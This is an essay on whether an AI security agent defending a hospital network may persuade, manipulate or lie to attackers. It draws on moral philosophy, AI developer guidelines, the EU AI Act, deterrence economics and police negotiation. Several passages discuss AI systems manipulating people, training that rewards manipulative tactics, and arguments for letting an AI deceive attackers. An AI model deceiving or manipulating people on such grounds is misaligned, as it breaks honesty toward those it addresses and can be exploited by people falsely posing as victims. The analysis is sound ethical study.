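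Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative then depends on whether it is accurate and proportionate. An accurate appeal doesn't invent victims or evoke an emotion the person has no reason to feel. The extortionist's junior partner joined last week, so she has no reason to feel guilty about the dozen hospitals he attacked before that. The night-shift technician has no reason to feel guilty at all, so the guard can't use guilt to keep her alert, even if it would work.

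Proportion is harder to judge, because a message can be excessive without saying anything false. Suppose an attack forces 200 patients to rebook appointments and puts one in danger because her scans won't load. The guard may talk mostly about her, since the danger to her is the most important consequence of the attack. It would go too far if it sent her photograph every few minutes, or told the extortionist that he was worthless and beyond forgiveness. He should feel guilty enough to take the harm seriously, but there is no formula for how much guilt that requires. Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for.

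Fear is easier to measure because the danger has odds. Suppose the police catch one extortionist in fifty, and those they catch go to prison for six years. The guard could accurately describe the cell, the noise at night and the birthdays the extortionist would miss, without mentioning the odds. The extortionist would then feel as if he were going to prison, even though he has a 98 per cent chance of getting away with it. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant facts as manipulation. One of his examples is a charity that doesn't tell donors how much of their money goes on salaries and other overheads. So if the guard knows the odds, it should give them, though an extortionist who learns that the risk is this low may not be very frightened.

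Even when guilt is fitting, appealing to it can be manipulative on some accounts. If the guard brings up the patients only because guilt tends to work, and would have used a false reason just as readily, it is careless in Klenk's sense. If it keeps on after he has understood, it is applying pressure. On Noggle's 1996 account, a guard that sincerely but wrongly believed a patient had died wouldn't be manipulating anyone by saying so. But a hospital would do better to hold its guard to an objective standard, because it can check the guard's messages against its own records much more easily than it can check the guard's sincerity.

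### When the speaker is an AI

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, quote Marcia Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone says she is sorry for manipulating a friend but didn't realise she was doing it. It is unclear whether a language model has intentions in the relevant sense. Some philosophers conclude that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and others attribute the manipulation to careless designers. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the person being manipulated, and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions.

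Klenk's view is probably the most useful for a hospital, because it directs attention to how the developers trained the guard. If they rewarded it whenever an intruder left, training would favour anything that drives intruders away, including methods that give them no reason to leave, even if nobody intended the guard to use them.

An AI might also express feelings it doesn't have. "I feel your pain" is a claim about the guard's inner life that nobody knows how to check. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a man who confided in a chatbot called Eliza about global warming. The chatbot reinforced his despair, and he relied on it more and more. The paper treats the emotional bond as part of the manipulation, since it can convince someone that he has a friend or lover who doesn't exist. The guard can avoid most of this by talking about the extortionist rather than itself. "You say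 you owe money to people who frighten you" shows that the guard was listening, without claiming that it feels anything. The guard also shouldn't let him think he is talking to a person.

The guard may know a great deal about the extortionist. *Defining Manipulation* describes a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, in order to keep them watching. A guard could likewise read years of the extortionist's forum posts in a few seconds and find the sentence most likely to upset him. This would be a clear case of hidden influence, because he wouldn't know why the sentence affected him so strongly. The guard could tell him where it got its information, but then he might reasonably take the message as a threat to expose him.

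An AI can repeat itself without getting tired, so a limit on repetition matters more for an AI guard than for a human negotiator, who eventually has to sleep. The AI could answer the extortionist for nine hours in the same even tone while he grew hungry and confused.

A developer might also run copies of the guard in a thousand hospitals, try different wordings, and keep those after which the most intruders left. If the developer looked only at departures, the messages would have been chosen without considering whether they gave anyone a reason to leave, even if every one were true. It would be better to check the messages for accuracy and proportion first, and test only those that pass.

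The results of such checks depend on how they define manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts reasons that people can consciously evaluate with influence that is often covert or exploits their vulnerabilities. It rightly notes that emotional framing can influence people apart from the merits of an argument, but a test that penalised all emotional language would also penalise an accurate account of the patients. *CogManip* counts compromise induced by coercion as manipulation, though most philosophers would treat coercion separately. A guard could therefore pass one test and fail another with the same behaviour.

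### Conditions on which the accounts largely agree

Gorin's account is stricter than the others about motives, and Cohen's allows only for degrees. With those reservations, a message to an attacker isn't manipulation if it meets all of these conditions:

- The guard has good grounds to believe it, and leaves out nothing that would change what the attacker should conclude.
- Any guilt or fear it arouses fits what he has done or what he risks, in kind and in degree.
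- The guard chose it because it shows him a reason to stop, and it doesn't exploit a weakness that has nothing to do with that reason.
- It would still make sense as an appeal to him if he knew what the guard wanted and how it had chosen its words.
- He can disagree or stop answering without the guard punishing him or wearing him down.

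## May a defender deceive or manipulate an attacker?

Those conditions protect the extortionist, and it isn't obvious that he deserves it. He has lied to the technician and is threatening to publish patients' records. If the guard could make him leave by writing one false sentence, many people would want the guard to write it.

### The murderer at the door

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the case of a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to such a man, even if the victim were a friend hiding in our house. The case is known as the murderer at the door, although Timmermann (2025) points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* that neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door.

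Constant reasoned that every duty corresponds to someone else's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. He held that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so the murderer can't complain of being lied to.

Kant took the accusation to be aimed at him and defended the position in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He thought a "right to the truth" made no sense, because truth isn't a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. In his view, we owe truthfulness to everyone. He agreed that the lie does the murderer no wrong, since the murderer is forcing an answer out of us. But he held that it wrongs humanity in general, because all contracts depend on trust in what people declare, and the lie helps destroy that trust.

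Kant also held the liar responsible for whatever follows. Suppose the friend has slipped out unseen, and the householder, thinking he is still inside, says he isn't at home. The murderer turns back, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thought the householder could justly be accused of causing the death. If the householder had told the truth as he knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

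Kant's argument about contracts is weak, because merchants won't stop believing each other when a householder misleads a murderer. Timmermann calls it "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. Kant's argument about consequences is one-sided. An honest answer can also get the friend killed, but Kant doesn't hold the truthful householder responsible for that. He needs a prior reason to treat honesty as the blameless choice, which is what Constant was disputing.

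In a modern argument, Seana Shiffrin shares Kant's concern about trust but rejects his conclusion. According to a review of her book *Speech Matters* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks lies are wrong because they damage the means by which people reliably inform each other. But she allows that some situations, including the one created by the murderer's question, justify suspending the presumption that people speak truthfully.

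Kant also assumed that the householder had to say yes or no. Timmermann explains that the murderer in the story threatens to kill the householder too if he keeps quiet. The guard is rarely in that position, since it can decline to answer. Augustine, whom Timmermann discusses in the introduction to his 2025 book on Kant's essay, offers an old precedent for declining. He praised a bishop called Firmus, who was hiding a fugitive and told the emperor's messengers that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and who kept to this under torture.

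Augustine also noticed that a refusal can reveal the answer. If someone asks whether the fugitive is in a particular house, replying "I won't answer that" effectively reveals that he is. Augustine recommended saying "I know where he is but I will never point it out". The guard has the same problem if it talks freely about most of the network but stops answering when the extortionist mentions one server. It can avoid this by refusing all questions about the network from the start.

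### Lying to a liar

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, tried to justify the lie to the murderer on Kant's own principles. Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that couldn't be a universal law. On her reading, a principle fails this test if its method would stop working once everybody used it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because lenders would stop believing borrowers. But the lie to the murderer passes. He conceals his purpose and supposes that the householder doesn't know who he is, so he would still expect an honest answer even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard argues that his own deception has left him "in a morally unprotected position".

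Korsgaard concedes that the argument fails if the murderer announces his aim, because he would then expect a lie. In that case, she thinks the householder may only refuse to answer, unless the murderer forces a reply. By this reasoning, the guard could lie to the extortionist when he poses as the hospital's software supplier, but not in the chat where he openly demands money, unless his threats count as forcing an answer.

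Timmermann finds it strange to make permission to lie depend on the murderer's dishonesty, particularly since the murderer in the older stories arrives with his sword drawn. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* rejects the argument and holds that the Formula of Universal Law does forbid the lie. The permission also depends on the deceiver's method, not his purpose. Korsgaard describes a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find people who deserve his money. Her argument allows someone who sees through him to lie to get some of it, though she thinks it would be better to tell him that his method is sneaky.

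Kant's Formula of Humanity is stricter. It forbids treating a person merely as a means, which includes treating them in ways they can't agree to. Nobody can agree to be deceived in the ordinary way, because a lie works only on someone who doesn't know it is one. Korsgaard compares lying to pulling levers in another person's reason to get a result. On this view, every lie is wrong, including a lie to a murderer.

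She keeps both formulas by giving them different roles. The Formula of Humanity is an ideal for how people should treat each other when others behave decently. The Formula of Universal Law is a minimum that always holds. Someone may depart from the ideal when living up to it would make him a "tool of evil", and it is appropriate for him to regret having to. Her householder may even have a duty to lie, out of concern for his friend and out of self-respect, because the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty as a resource.

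A critic can ask how anyone can tell when circumstances are evil enough. Korsgaard doesn't want to answer "when the consequences would be very bad", because slightly bad consequences would then seem to justify slightly smaller departures. Her own test still takes judgement. A householder facing an armed man can probably apply it, but the guard would have to apply it to a stranger it knows only through text.

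### What an attacker loses by attacking

A different argument starts from how the attacker's own actions affect his rights. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person liable to a defensive harm if, because of how he has acted, the harm would neither wrong him nor violate his rights. Being liable to be killed differs from deserving it, because only desert gives a reason to kill someone even when nobody needs protecting.

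McMahan thinks people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, created by an action that was not in fact justified. An unjust threat is a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to it and hasn't agreed to it. The person responsible needn't be blameworthy. A careful driver whose well-kept car veers towards a pedestrian is liable, because he chose an activity he knew carried a small risk to others. A man about to make a call on a phone that someone has secretly wired to a bomb isn't liable, because he couldn't have foreseen the danger. McMahan also treats liability as a matter of degree, so a defender may do more to a fully culpable attacker than to a partly excused one.

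The extortionist is liable on any of these views, so it may seem that the guard can also lie to him, since someone who can't complain about having his arm broken can hardly complain about being lied to. Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, similarly argues that people who threaten others' fundamental rights have forfeited their right not to be deceived. In her example, a spy befriends guerrilla fighters under a false identity to learn about a planned attack. *Review of “The Ethics of Undercover Policing”* explains how Christopher Nathan applies the same idea to undercover police. In Nathan's view, a gang leader makes himself liable to deception and manipulation. His mother, who thinks his business is honest, is not liable, so an officer may deceive her only as a lesser evil and may owe her something afterwards.

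But the argument that a defender who may use force may also lie assumes that lying is a milder form of the same thing, which Kantians deny. Korsgaard reports that Kant thought lying worse in itself than coercion because it violates autonomy more directly. She thinks kicking the murderer off the porch is "cleaner" than lying to him, if the householder can do it without seriously hurting him, and she quotes Cardinal Newman, who recommended knocking the man down and calling the police. Some writers on self-defence also hold that a person is liable only to harm brought about in certain ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021). So liability to force doesn't strictly imply liability to deception. Still, most attackers would presumably rather be lied to than have an arm broken, and a defender who ignores that preference to respect the attacker's dignity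 needs a good explanation.

Even a liable attacker keeps some protection. A defensive measure has to be proportionate, so a defender may not use a flamethrower to prevent a slap. It also has to be necessary, which roughly means that the defender must choose the available option that does the least harm, with harm to the attacker counting less than harm to innocent people.

These limits rule out many of the lies the guard might want to tell. If it can close the extortionist's connection, it doesn't need to invent a police raid. Necessity also depends on the chances of success. The encyclopedia gives the example of a victim who has a 90 per cent chance of saving himself if he kills his attacker, and a 10 per cent chance if he breaks the attacker's arm. Killing seems necessary, but less clearly so if breaking the arm would work 70 per cent of the time. In the same way, a lie is easier to justify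 when honest refusal has almost no chance of working. The lie must also be proportionate, so "the board is still in a meeting" would be much easier to justify than "your daughter has been in an accident".

Lies told to catch an attacker need a further justification. The reviewer imagines an undercover officer who could end a gang's activities immediately by emptying its bank accounts, but keeps deceiving its leader to collect evidence for a trial. If the leader is liable only because of the threat he poses, the principle of necessity requires the officer to empty the accounts. The reviewer suggests that undercover policing is justified more by what criminals deserve. A hospital is in the same position as the officer if it keeps an extortionist talking with false promises after its engineers have locked him out. It is no longer defending anyone from that attack, and a private hospital has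 a weaker claim than the police to see that people get what they deserve.

### The captured bomber

Most of these arguments concern lies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to test whether manipulation can be justified. Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and wants to keep its location secret until it explodes. Irving, an FBI interrogator, could manipulate her into revealing it.

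If manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, Irving must not manipulate Tonya. This view is as hard to accept as Kant's view of lying, and few philosophers hold it. Alternatively, manipulation might always count against an action but sometimes be outweighed, here by the lives at stake. Irving may then manipulate Tonya, but he should use an honest method if one would work. Or there might be only a presumption against manipulation, which Tonya's conduct removes. Irving would then do nothing wrong by manipulating her, and would have no moral reason to prefer an honest method even if he had one.

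The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the last two views. She holds that manipulation isn't wrong at all in some settings, for example when an actor plays on an audience's emotions or a footballer feints. In other settings it is wrong to some degree, but preventing a great harm can outweigh the wrong.

Liability theorists will tend to think Irving does nothing wrong, because Tonya has no right that he could violate. Others call police deception a case of "dirty hands", in which an officer does a real wrong for the sake of something more important. Nathan criticises that description, and *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’* (2024) defends a version of it against him.

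The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because anyone who accepts a necessity requirement will tell Irving to try the honest method first, whether or not Tonya has lost her rights. The remaining disagreement is mainly about regret. Helga Varden's entry on Kant's essay, *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, offers a reading of Kant that explains such regret. She argues that a lie to a murderer is "formally" wrong but not "materially" wrong. It wrongs nobody in particular, but it doesn't fit a world in which people treat each other rightly. On this reading, people who lied to Nazi soldiers to protect Jews in hiding wronged no soldier but could still regret having had to lie.

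The bomber case also makes manipulation look better than it would to someone deciding in advance. The story stipulates that Tonya planted the bomb and that Irving will learn its location if he manipulates her, but a real interrogator knows neither for certain.

### Why an AI might face a stricter rule

Even if a person may sometimes lie to an attacker, it doesn't follow that a developer should build an AI that does so, because the developer is choosing a policy for every conversation the AI will have.

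The guard will sometimes be wrong about who is attacking. Suppose its copies hold 100,000 suspicious conversations a year, of which 1,000 are with real attackers, and it judges 95 per cent of each group correctly. It will recognise 950 attackers and mistake 4,950 innocent people for attackers. If it may lie to everyone it judges to be an attacker, more than four in five of those people will be innocent and will have lost no rights. In one of McMahan's examples, the innocent twin of an escaped murderer knocks at a house to ask for help, and the frightened resident attacks him. Her mistake is reasonable, but on the responsibility account she becomes liable and he does not.

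Supporters of an exception can reply that the guard should lie only when it is nearly certain that it faces an attacker. The extortionist, for example, has put his demand in writing. This rule would prevent most of the errors, though a security tester hired by the hospital to stage an attack might write the same words. Supporters can also point out that honest defences sometimes harm innocent people. A doctor wrongly locked out of the system may suffer more than one who hears a small lie.

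Kant's weakest argument, that a lie undermines trust in declarations generally, is more convincing when applied to a widely used AI model. One householder's lie can't have that effect, but a model's lies can undermine trust in its own statements, as Anthropic's point about repeated games implies. If the developer announced that the model lied to attackers, anyone who feared being mistaken for an attacker would have reason to doubt it. That includes the people an honest guard has the best chance of persuading, such as the extortionist's wavering junior partner. If the developer kept the exception secret, a single published chat log could reveal it.

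The reply is that men like the extortionist don't trust the guard anyway, and that a narrow exception might do little to reduce everyone else's trust, just as most people don't distrust a neighbour who once lied to a burglar. That may be right about human neighbours, whose character we can judge in other ways, but nobody has measured how much a known exception would reduce trust in an AI.

Using the same model in many places also multiplies its mistakes. Anthropic's constitution notes that every copy of a model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so the copies tend to make the same errors. If a false story persuades one copy of the guard that a caller is an attacker, it will probably persuade the others. But the benefits multiply too, because a lie that saved one hospital might also save many others.

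An exception would also give people a reason to pose as victims. A man could tell an AI that his former wife was stalking him and ask it to trick her into revealing her address. The trick might be justified if his story were true, but the AI usually couldn't check, and if he were the stalker, it would be helping him find her. Liars can misuse any kind of help, and developers don't forbid all of it for that reason, but deception is more dangerous than most kinds because the person deceived gets no chance to correct the story.

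The hardest objection to answer is that the strict rule can harm victims. If a lie would have saved a patient, following the rule means letting her die to protect the reliability of a system she may never have used. Blaming the extortionist doesn't help her. Korsgaard herself calls it "grotesque" to say only that I told the truth and the bad results aren't my responsibility. The objection is also stronger against a hospital than against a householder, because the hospital chose the rule in advance and the patients bear the risk.

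On balance, the strict rule seems reasonable for a guard that can refuse to answer, block the intruder and alert a human, because those options leave few cases in which only a lie would work. The human, who knows more about the situation and is accountable for the decision, can then choose whether to lie. The rule is much harder to defend for a system that works alone and can only talk.

### What the present rules say

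Anthropic's constitution comes closest to the strict rule. It says that Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies or false impressions made out of true statements. It makes no exception for attackers. Anthropic describes honesty as close to, but not one of, the hard constraints, the few limits that Claude must keep whatever the argument. The constitution also rules out manipulating people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may still decline to reveal things, and a role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying.

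OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is more flexible. By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead the user, either by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out important information. Instructions can change that default to some extent, for example by giving the assistant a fictional character to play. The Model Spec also says the assistant shouldn't steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example through psychological manipulation. No clause permits lying to people because they are attackers. But the Model Spec describes these duties mainly as duties to users, so what the assistant owes to an outsider, such as an extortionist who sends an email, is less clear.

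The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices and doesn't impose a general duty of honesty. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

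The article has no exception for attackers, but the guard could often lie to one without breaking it. If the guard falsely says that the police are on their way and the extortionist logs off, it has deceived him and changed his decision, but it probably hasn't done him significant harm. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion or manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause such harm. The lie might break the article if it drove him to injure himself or provoked him into publishing the patients' records, since harm to other people also counts.

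The Act does make an exception for crime-fighting in Article 50, which generally requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, so a police chatbot might lawfully let a suspect believe he was talking to a person. A hospital's AI guard would need the same legal authorisation, and the hospital can't provide it simply by employing the guard to watch its network.

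## When can honest words change an attacker's decision?

The strictest of those rules requires everything the guard tells the extortionist to be true. Whether a true statement makes the extortionist leave depends on what he already believed and how much he stands to gain.

### A simple model

Suppose an attacker compares the attack with the best other use of his time. He goes ahead if

pG − qL > A

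where p is the chance he thinks he has of succeeding, G is what success is worth to him, q is the chance he thinks he has of being caught, L is what he would lose if caught, and A is the value of his best alternative. These are all his own estimates, and he may be wrong about any of them. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, treats deterrence as the same kind of weighing of costs against benefits.

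If the extortionist puts p at 0.4, q at 0.2, and both G and L at €100,000, the attack is worth 0.4 × €100,000 − 0.2 × €100,000 = €20,000 to him. His best alternative is honest programming work worth €10,000, so he would attack. If the guard first shows him that the hospital can restore its servers by morning, he might lower p to 0.25. The attack would then be worth €5,000, and he would take the programming work.

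If G is 1,000, the same news lowers the value of the attack from 380 to 230. He believes the guard and attacks anyway.

Many determined attackers are probably in this second position, because someone who spends weeks on one hospital expects a lot from it. Timing also matters, because news that could turn an attacker away before he breaks in may not stop him once he is inside the network. By then p might be 0.7 even with G at 100, and cutting p by 0.15 would still leave the attack worth 35.

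The table shows how far each kind of message would have to shift his original estimates to stop him, if nothing else changed.

| Message | Term | Shift needed if G is 100 | Shift needed if G is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of strong defences | p | 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.03 |
| Evidence that attackers get caught | q | 0.2 to 0.3 | Impossible, since q can't exceed 1 |
| Evidence of heavy penalties | L | 100 to 150 | 100 to 1,950 |
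| An account of the victims' suffering | G | 100 to 75 | 1,000 to 75 |
| A better way out | A | 10 to 20 | 10 to 380 |

A threat can also raise L, but the guard has given up threats.

Evidence of working backups should make an extortionist less confident of being paid. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 extortion attacks on organisations, mostly from Dutch police files. About a quarter of the victims paid, and those with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to. But the study measured what victims did, so it doesn't show that attackers gave up when they heard about the backups. Attackers who had also copied the victim's data were more likely to open negotiations, presumably because backups can't prevent them from publishing it.

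Describing the victims' suffering lowers G only if the attacker cares about them. It can also make the attack more attractive. Extortionists often choose hospitals because hospitals tend to pay rather than endanger patients, as CCDCOE notes in its account of the Düsseldorf case. Learning that their target was a hospital made the Düsseldorf attackers give up, but it might make others raise p.

Victims often make such appeals. *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, by Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues, found that victims rely on justifications, requests and appeals to fairness, which turn the extortion into a negotiation. In a chat published by Ransomware.live, a charity told a gang that a leak would hurt its donors and the vulnerable people it supported. The gang lowered its minimum from $85,000 to $60,000 but continued the extortion. It may not have acted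 out of sympathy, since a smaller demand is also more likely to be paid.

The attacker's alternatives include other victims. *Choosing What to Protect* (2023) presents a model in which a defender who puts more resources into one site makes attacks on the others more likely. If the guard persuades the extortionist that this hospital isn't worth the trouble, the extortionist may try the hospital in the next town instead of taking the programming work.

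### Why he has no reason to believe the guard

So far, the extortionist has believed what the guard tells him. Now suppose that half of all hospitals are strong, with a true p of 0.25, and half are weak, with a true p of 0.55. He can't tell which is which, so he uses the average, 0.4. Both kinds want him to leave. If saying "we are well defended" were enough to make him go, the weak hospitals would say it too. He would then hear it from every hospital, so his estimate would stay at 0.4.

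Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and the listener can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. When neither can do better by changing strategy alone (an equilibrium), the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The further their interests diverge, the less the receiver can learn. If their interests are exactly opposed, cheap talk is worth no more to either side than messages that carry no information, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

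Extortionists have the same problem when they promise a key, since a victim who doubts that the key works has little reason to pay. They offer proof. In one negotiation that Meurs and colleagues quote, the gang Akira invited the victim to upload two or three locked files, which it would unlock for free. The guard could likewise let the extortionist name any harmless file he has locked, such as last week's canteen menu, and then send him a copy from the backup. A hospital without a working backup couldn't do that, so the copy would be evidence that the backup works. The Düsseldorf police also made a claim the attackers could check, since it concerned servers they had just broken into.

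Proving a claim can expose information the defender needs to keep secret. When North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first avoided explaining fully how it knew who was responsible, and many technical experts doubted it. The doubts faded after a press leak suggested that American agencies had access to North Korean networks, but, as Nye points out, the leak also disclosed a sensitive source. The guard should therefore prefer evidence that stays useful after the attacker has seen it. For example, a backup on a disconnected disk still works after the attacker learns about it, but a decoy file doesn't.

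A reputation for honesty can partly replace proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk, where speakers can lie without penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A guard known never to lie is close to that end, so its statements count as evidence even when it has no document to show, unlike those of a bluffing defender.

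The extortionist has only just met the guard, but a hospital could publish what its guard told past intruders and what happened next, and let outsiders check the record. He might still suspect that a frightened administrator was now writing the guard's messages.

A listener can test an argument for himself, unlike a report. In a case from 2020 that Meurs and colleagues describe, a manufacturer paid a ransom and received only one of three keys. It told the attacker that failing to deliver the others would ruin his reputation, and he released them without asking for more money. He could see, without trusting the manufacturer, that future victims wouldn't pay someone known for keeping the keys. The argument helped a victim who had already paid, which is very different from persuading someone not to attack.

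### When silence reveals weakness

When defenders can offer verifiable evidence of strength, an honest guard that speaks only when its defences are strong reveals their weakness by staying silent. The strong hospitals prove their strength, and the extortionist leaves them alone. The weak ones can't offer that proof and won't lie, so they say nothing. He soon works out that a silent hospital is weak and raises p from 0.4 to 0.55, which makes the attack worth 35 instead of 20. A defender willing to bluff could try to hide its weakness.

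Adding intermediate grades doesn't help. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains economist Paul Milgrom's 1981 "unraveling" argument about firms with good or bad news. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that no silent firm has the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on down until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

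Real people don't always reason this far. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers from accurate ones. About 95 per cent of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence earned them more, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Only players who learned the true number after every round eventually behaved as Milgrom's argument predicts.

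An extortionist on his first job may therefore miss what the guard's silence means. A gang with hundreds of victims gets feedback much like those players did, because it learns after each break-in how good the defences were. So the trap is probably most serious with experienced attackers, whom the guard has most reason to worry about.

The guard can avoid it by always disclosing its defences or never disclosing them. Which is better depends on how much the average attack is worth compared with A. If A is 10, silence leaves every hospital worth attacking, because the average attack is worth 20. Disclosure protects the strong hospitals but directs the extortionist to the weak ones. If A is 25, silence protects every hospital, while disclosure exposes the weak ones, where an attack is worth 35. The same arithmetic applies to one hospital whose defences are strong in some weeks and weak in others.

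The guard has to stay silent about some good news as well as bad. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, shows in a model that speakers can make their silences less suspicious by sometimes or always concealing good news along with the bad. But this means the guard can't mention its backups on the night when doing so would have made the extortionist leave. The hospital's visible actions can also give information away. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) describe a model by Robert Powell in which the defender allocates its resources without regard to which sites are vulnerable, so that the attacker can't infer anything from the allocation.

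Car theft provides some evidence that this kind of secrecy can work. Lojack is a hidden tracker that helps police recover stolen cars, and nothing on the car shows that it has one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that Lojack was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities. Boston's theft rate fell by 50 per cent after Lojack was introduced, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, though other changes may account for part of the fall. Owners without trackers benefited too, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one.

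In Mexico, by contrast, Ford put the tracker in certain new models in some states. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48 per cent, but that 18 per cent of the reduction shifted to unprotected cars of the same models in other states. Both studies measured the effect of a device that catches thieves, so they provide little evidence about what an announcement alone would do. But they suggest that a group of hospitals might truthfully say that some of its sites have extra protection without saying which.

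Uniform disclosure would mean publishing the result of every backup test, including the failures. The extortionist could then check the record, but he could also use a failed test to time his attack. Disclosure is also riskier when the guard doesn't know who is listening. For example, learning that the network holds children's records may deter the extortionist's junior partner but attract the extortionist.

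The best compromise is probably for the guard to decide what to disclose by subject. It can always disclose facts that don't change from night to night, such as the hospital's policy of reporting every intrusion, and never discuss the state of particular defences. This also makes it easier to avoid misleading omissions.

### Nye's four routes

The model doesn't specify what the guard should talk about. Nye describes four ways to discourage attacks on computer systems: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. He acknowledges that purists would call only punishment, or punishment and denial, "deterrence".

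**Punishment** affects q and L. The defender has to work out who attacked, which can take years. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang. An honest guard can therefore rarely tell the extortionist that anyone knows who he is. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled a defender who can signal a capacity to retaliate but can't reliably identify the attacker. Signalling deters attacks in some equilibria, but in another the defender gains by provoking more of them.

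**Denial** lowers p and uses up the attacker's time, and it works even if nobody knows who the attacker is. Nye thinks it can stop some criminals but not the intelligence services of major powers, which will eventually get through most defences. Using up an attacker's time may matter less now that an AI agent can do much of the work unattended.

**Entanglement** means that a successful attack would also hurt the attacker, which lowers G. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell dollars to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. Nye compares some criminals to parasites that suffer if they kill their host. The guard could make this point to an extortionist whose demand would bankrupt the hospital, though the extortionist might only lower the demand.

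**Norms** can make an attack damaging to the attacker's reputation, even among extortionists. The ransomware gang LockBit apologised to the children's hospital SickKids, gave it a free decryption key and expelled the partner that had broken the gang's rules, as HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Issues Rare Apology For Attacking SickKids Hospital* reports. But other hospitals attacked with LockBit still faced ransom demands, so appealing to those rules might not have worked.

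It is hard to show that any of these routes worked in a particular case. Eight days before the 2016 presidential election, the United States reportedly warned Russia over a hotline. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the Obama administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals. If so, the hacking might have slowed without any warning. Field tests of warnings to online offenders can better show whether a warning worked, because some offenders get no warning and can be compared with those who do.

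### Attackers the model fits badly

The model assumes that an attacker weighs gains against losses and dislikes being caught, but some ideological attackers want the trial, the publicity or martyrdom. For them L is negative, so a truthful warning that they will be caught makes the attack more attractive. Nye thinks suicidal attackers are always difficult to deter, but adds that denial can deter even terrorists. Someone willing to die for a cause may still not want to die in an attempt that fails. Evidence about p could therefore dissuade him when warnings about punishment don't, unless he values the attempt itself.

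Grief can also lower A and L. Suppose a man's daughter died in the hospital, and he wants to destroy the surgeon's records. He doesn't expect to enjoy anything again, so A is close to zero. Prison would take little from him, so L is too. With p at 0.4 and G at 100, the attack is worth about 40 to him, and the usual warnings would barely change that. A message about backups won't raise A, because he would need some reason to care about next week.

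The sacked porter deleting the rota at midnight may be acting without estimating his chances. He could agree that he will probably be caught and still keep typing, because the consequences seem unreal while he is angry. In an emotional crisis like his, time may help more than any new fact.

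## Can talking stop violence that has begun or is about to begin?

For half a century, police negotiators have assumed that time helps. New York City's police formed a hostage negotiation team in 1973, after the attack on the Munich Olympics, the Attica prison riot and two Brooklyn robberies that had turned into sieges. *Negotiating with the Unknown* (Volpe and Cambria, 2007) dates the deliberate use of police negotiators from that team. Before arguing with someone like the porter, negotiators try to get him into a state where he can follow an argument.

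### How a negotiation runs

The FBI teaches the method as a "Behavioral Change Stairway" with five steps. Wells, in *Transitions in Negotiation*, gives the example of a father who has barricaded himself at home with his daughter and is threatening to kill her and himself. With him, the steps might go like this:

1. Active listening: the negotiator asks open questions, repeats his points in her own words, names the emotion she hears and leaves pauses for him to fill.
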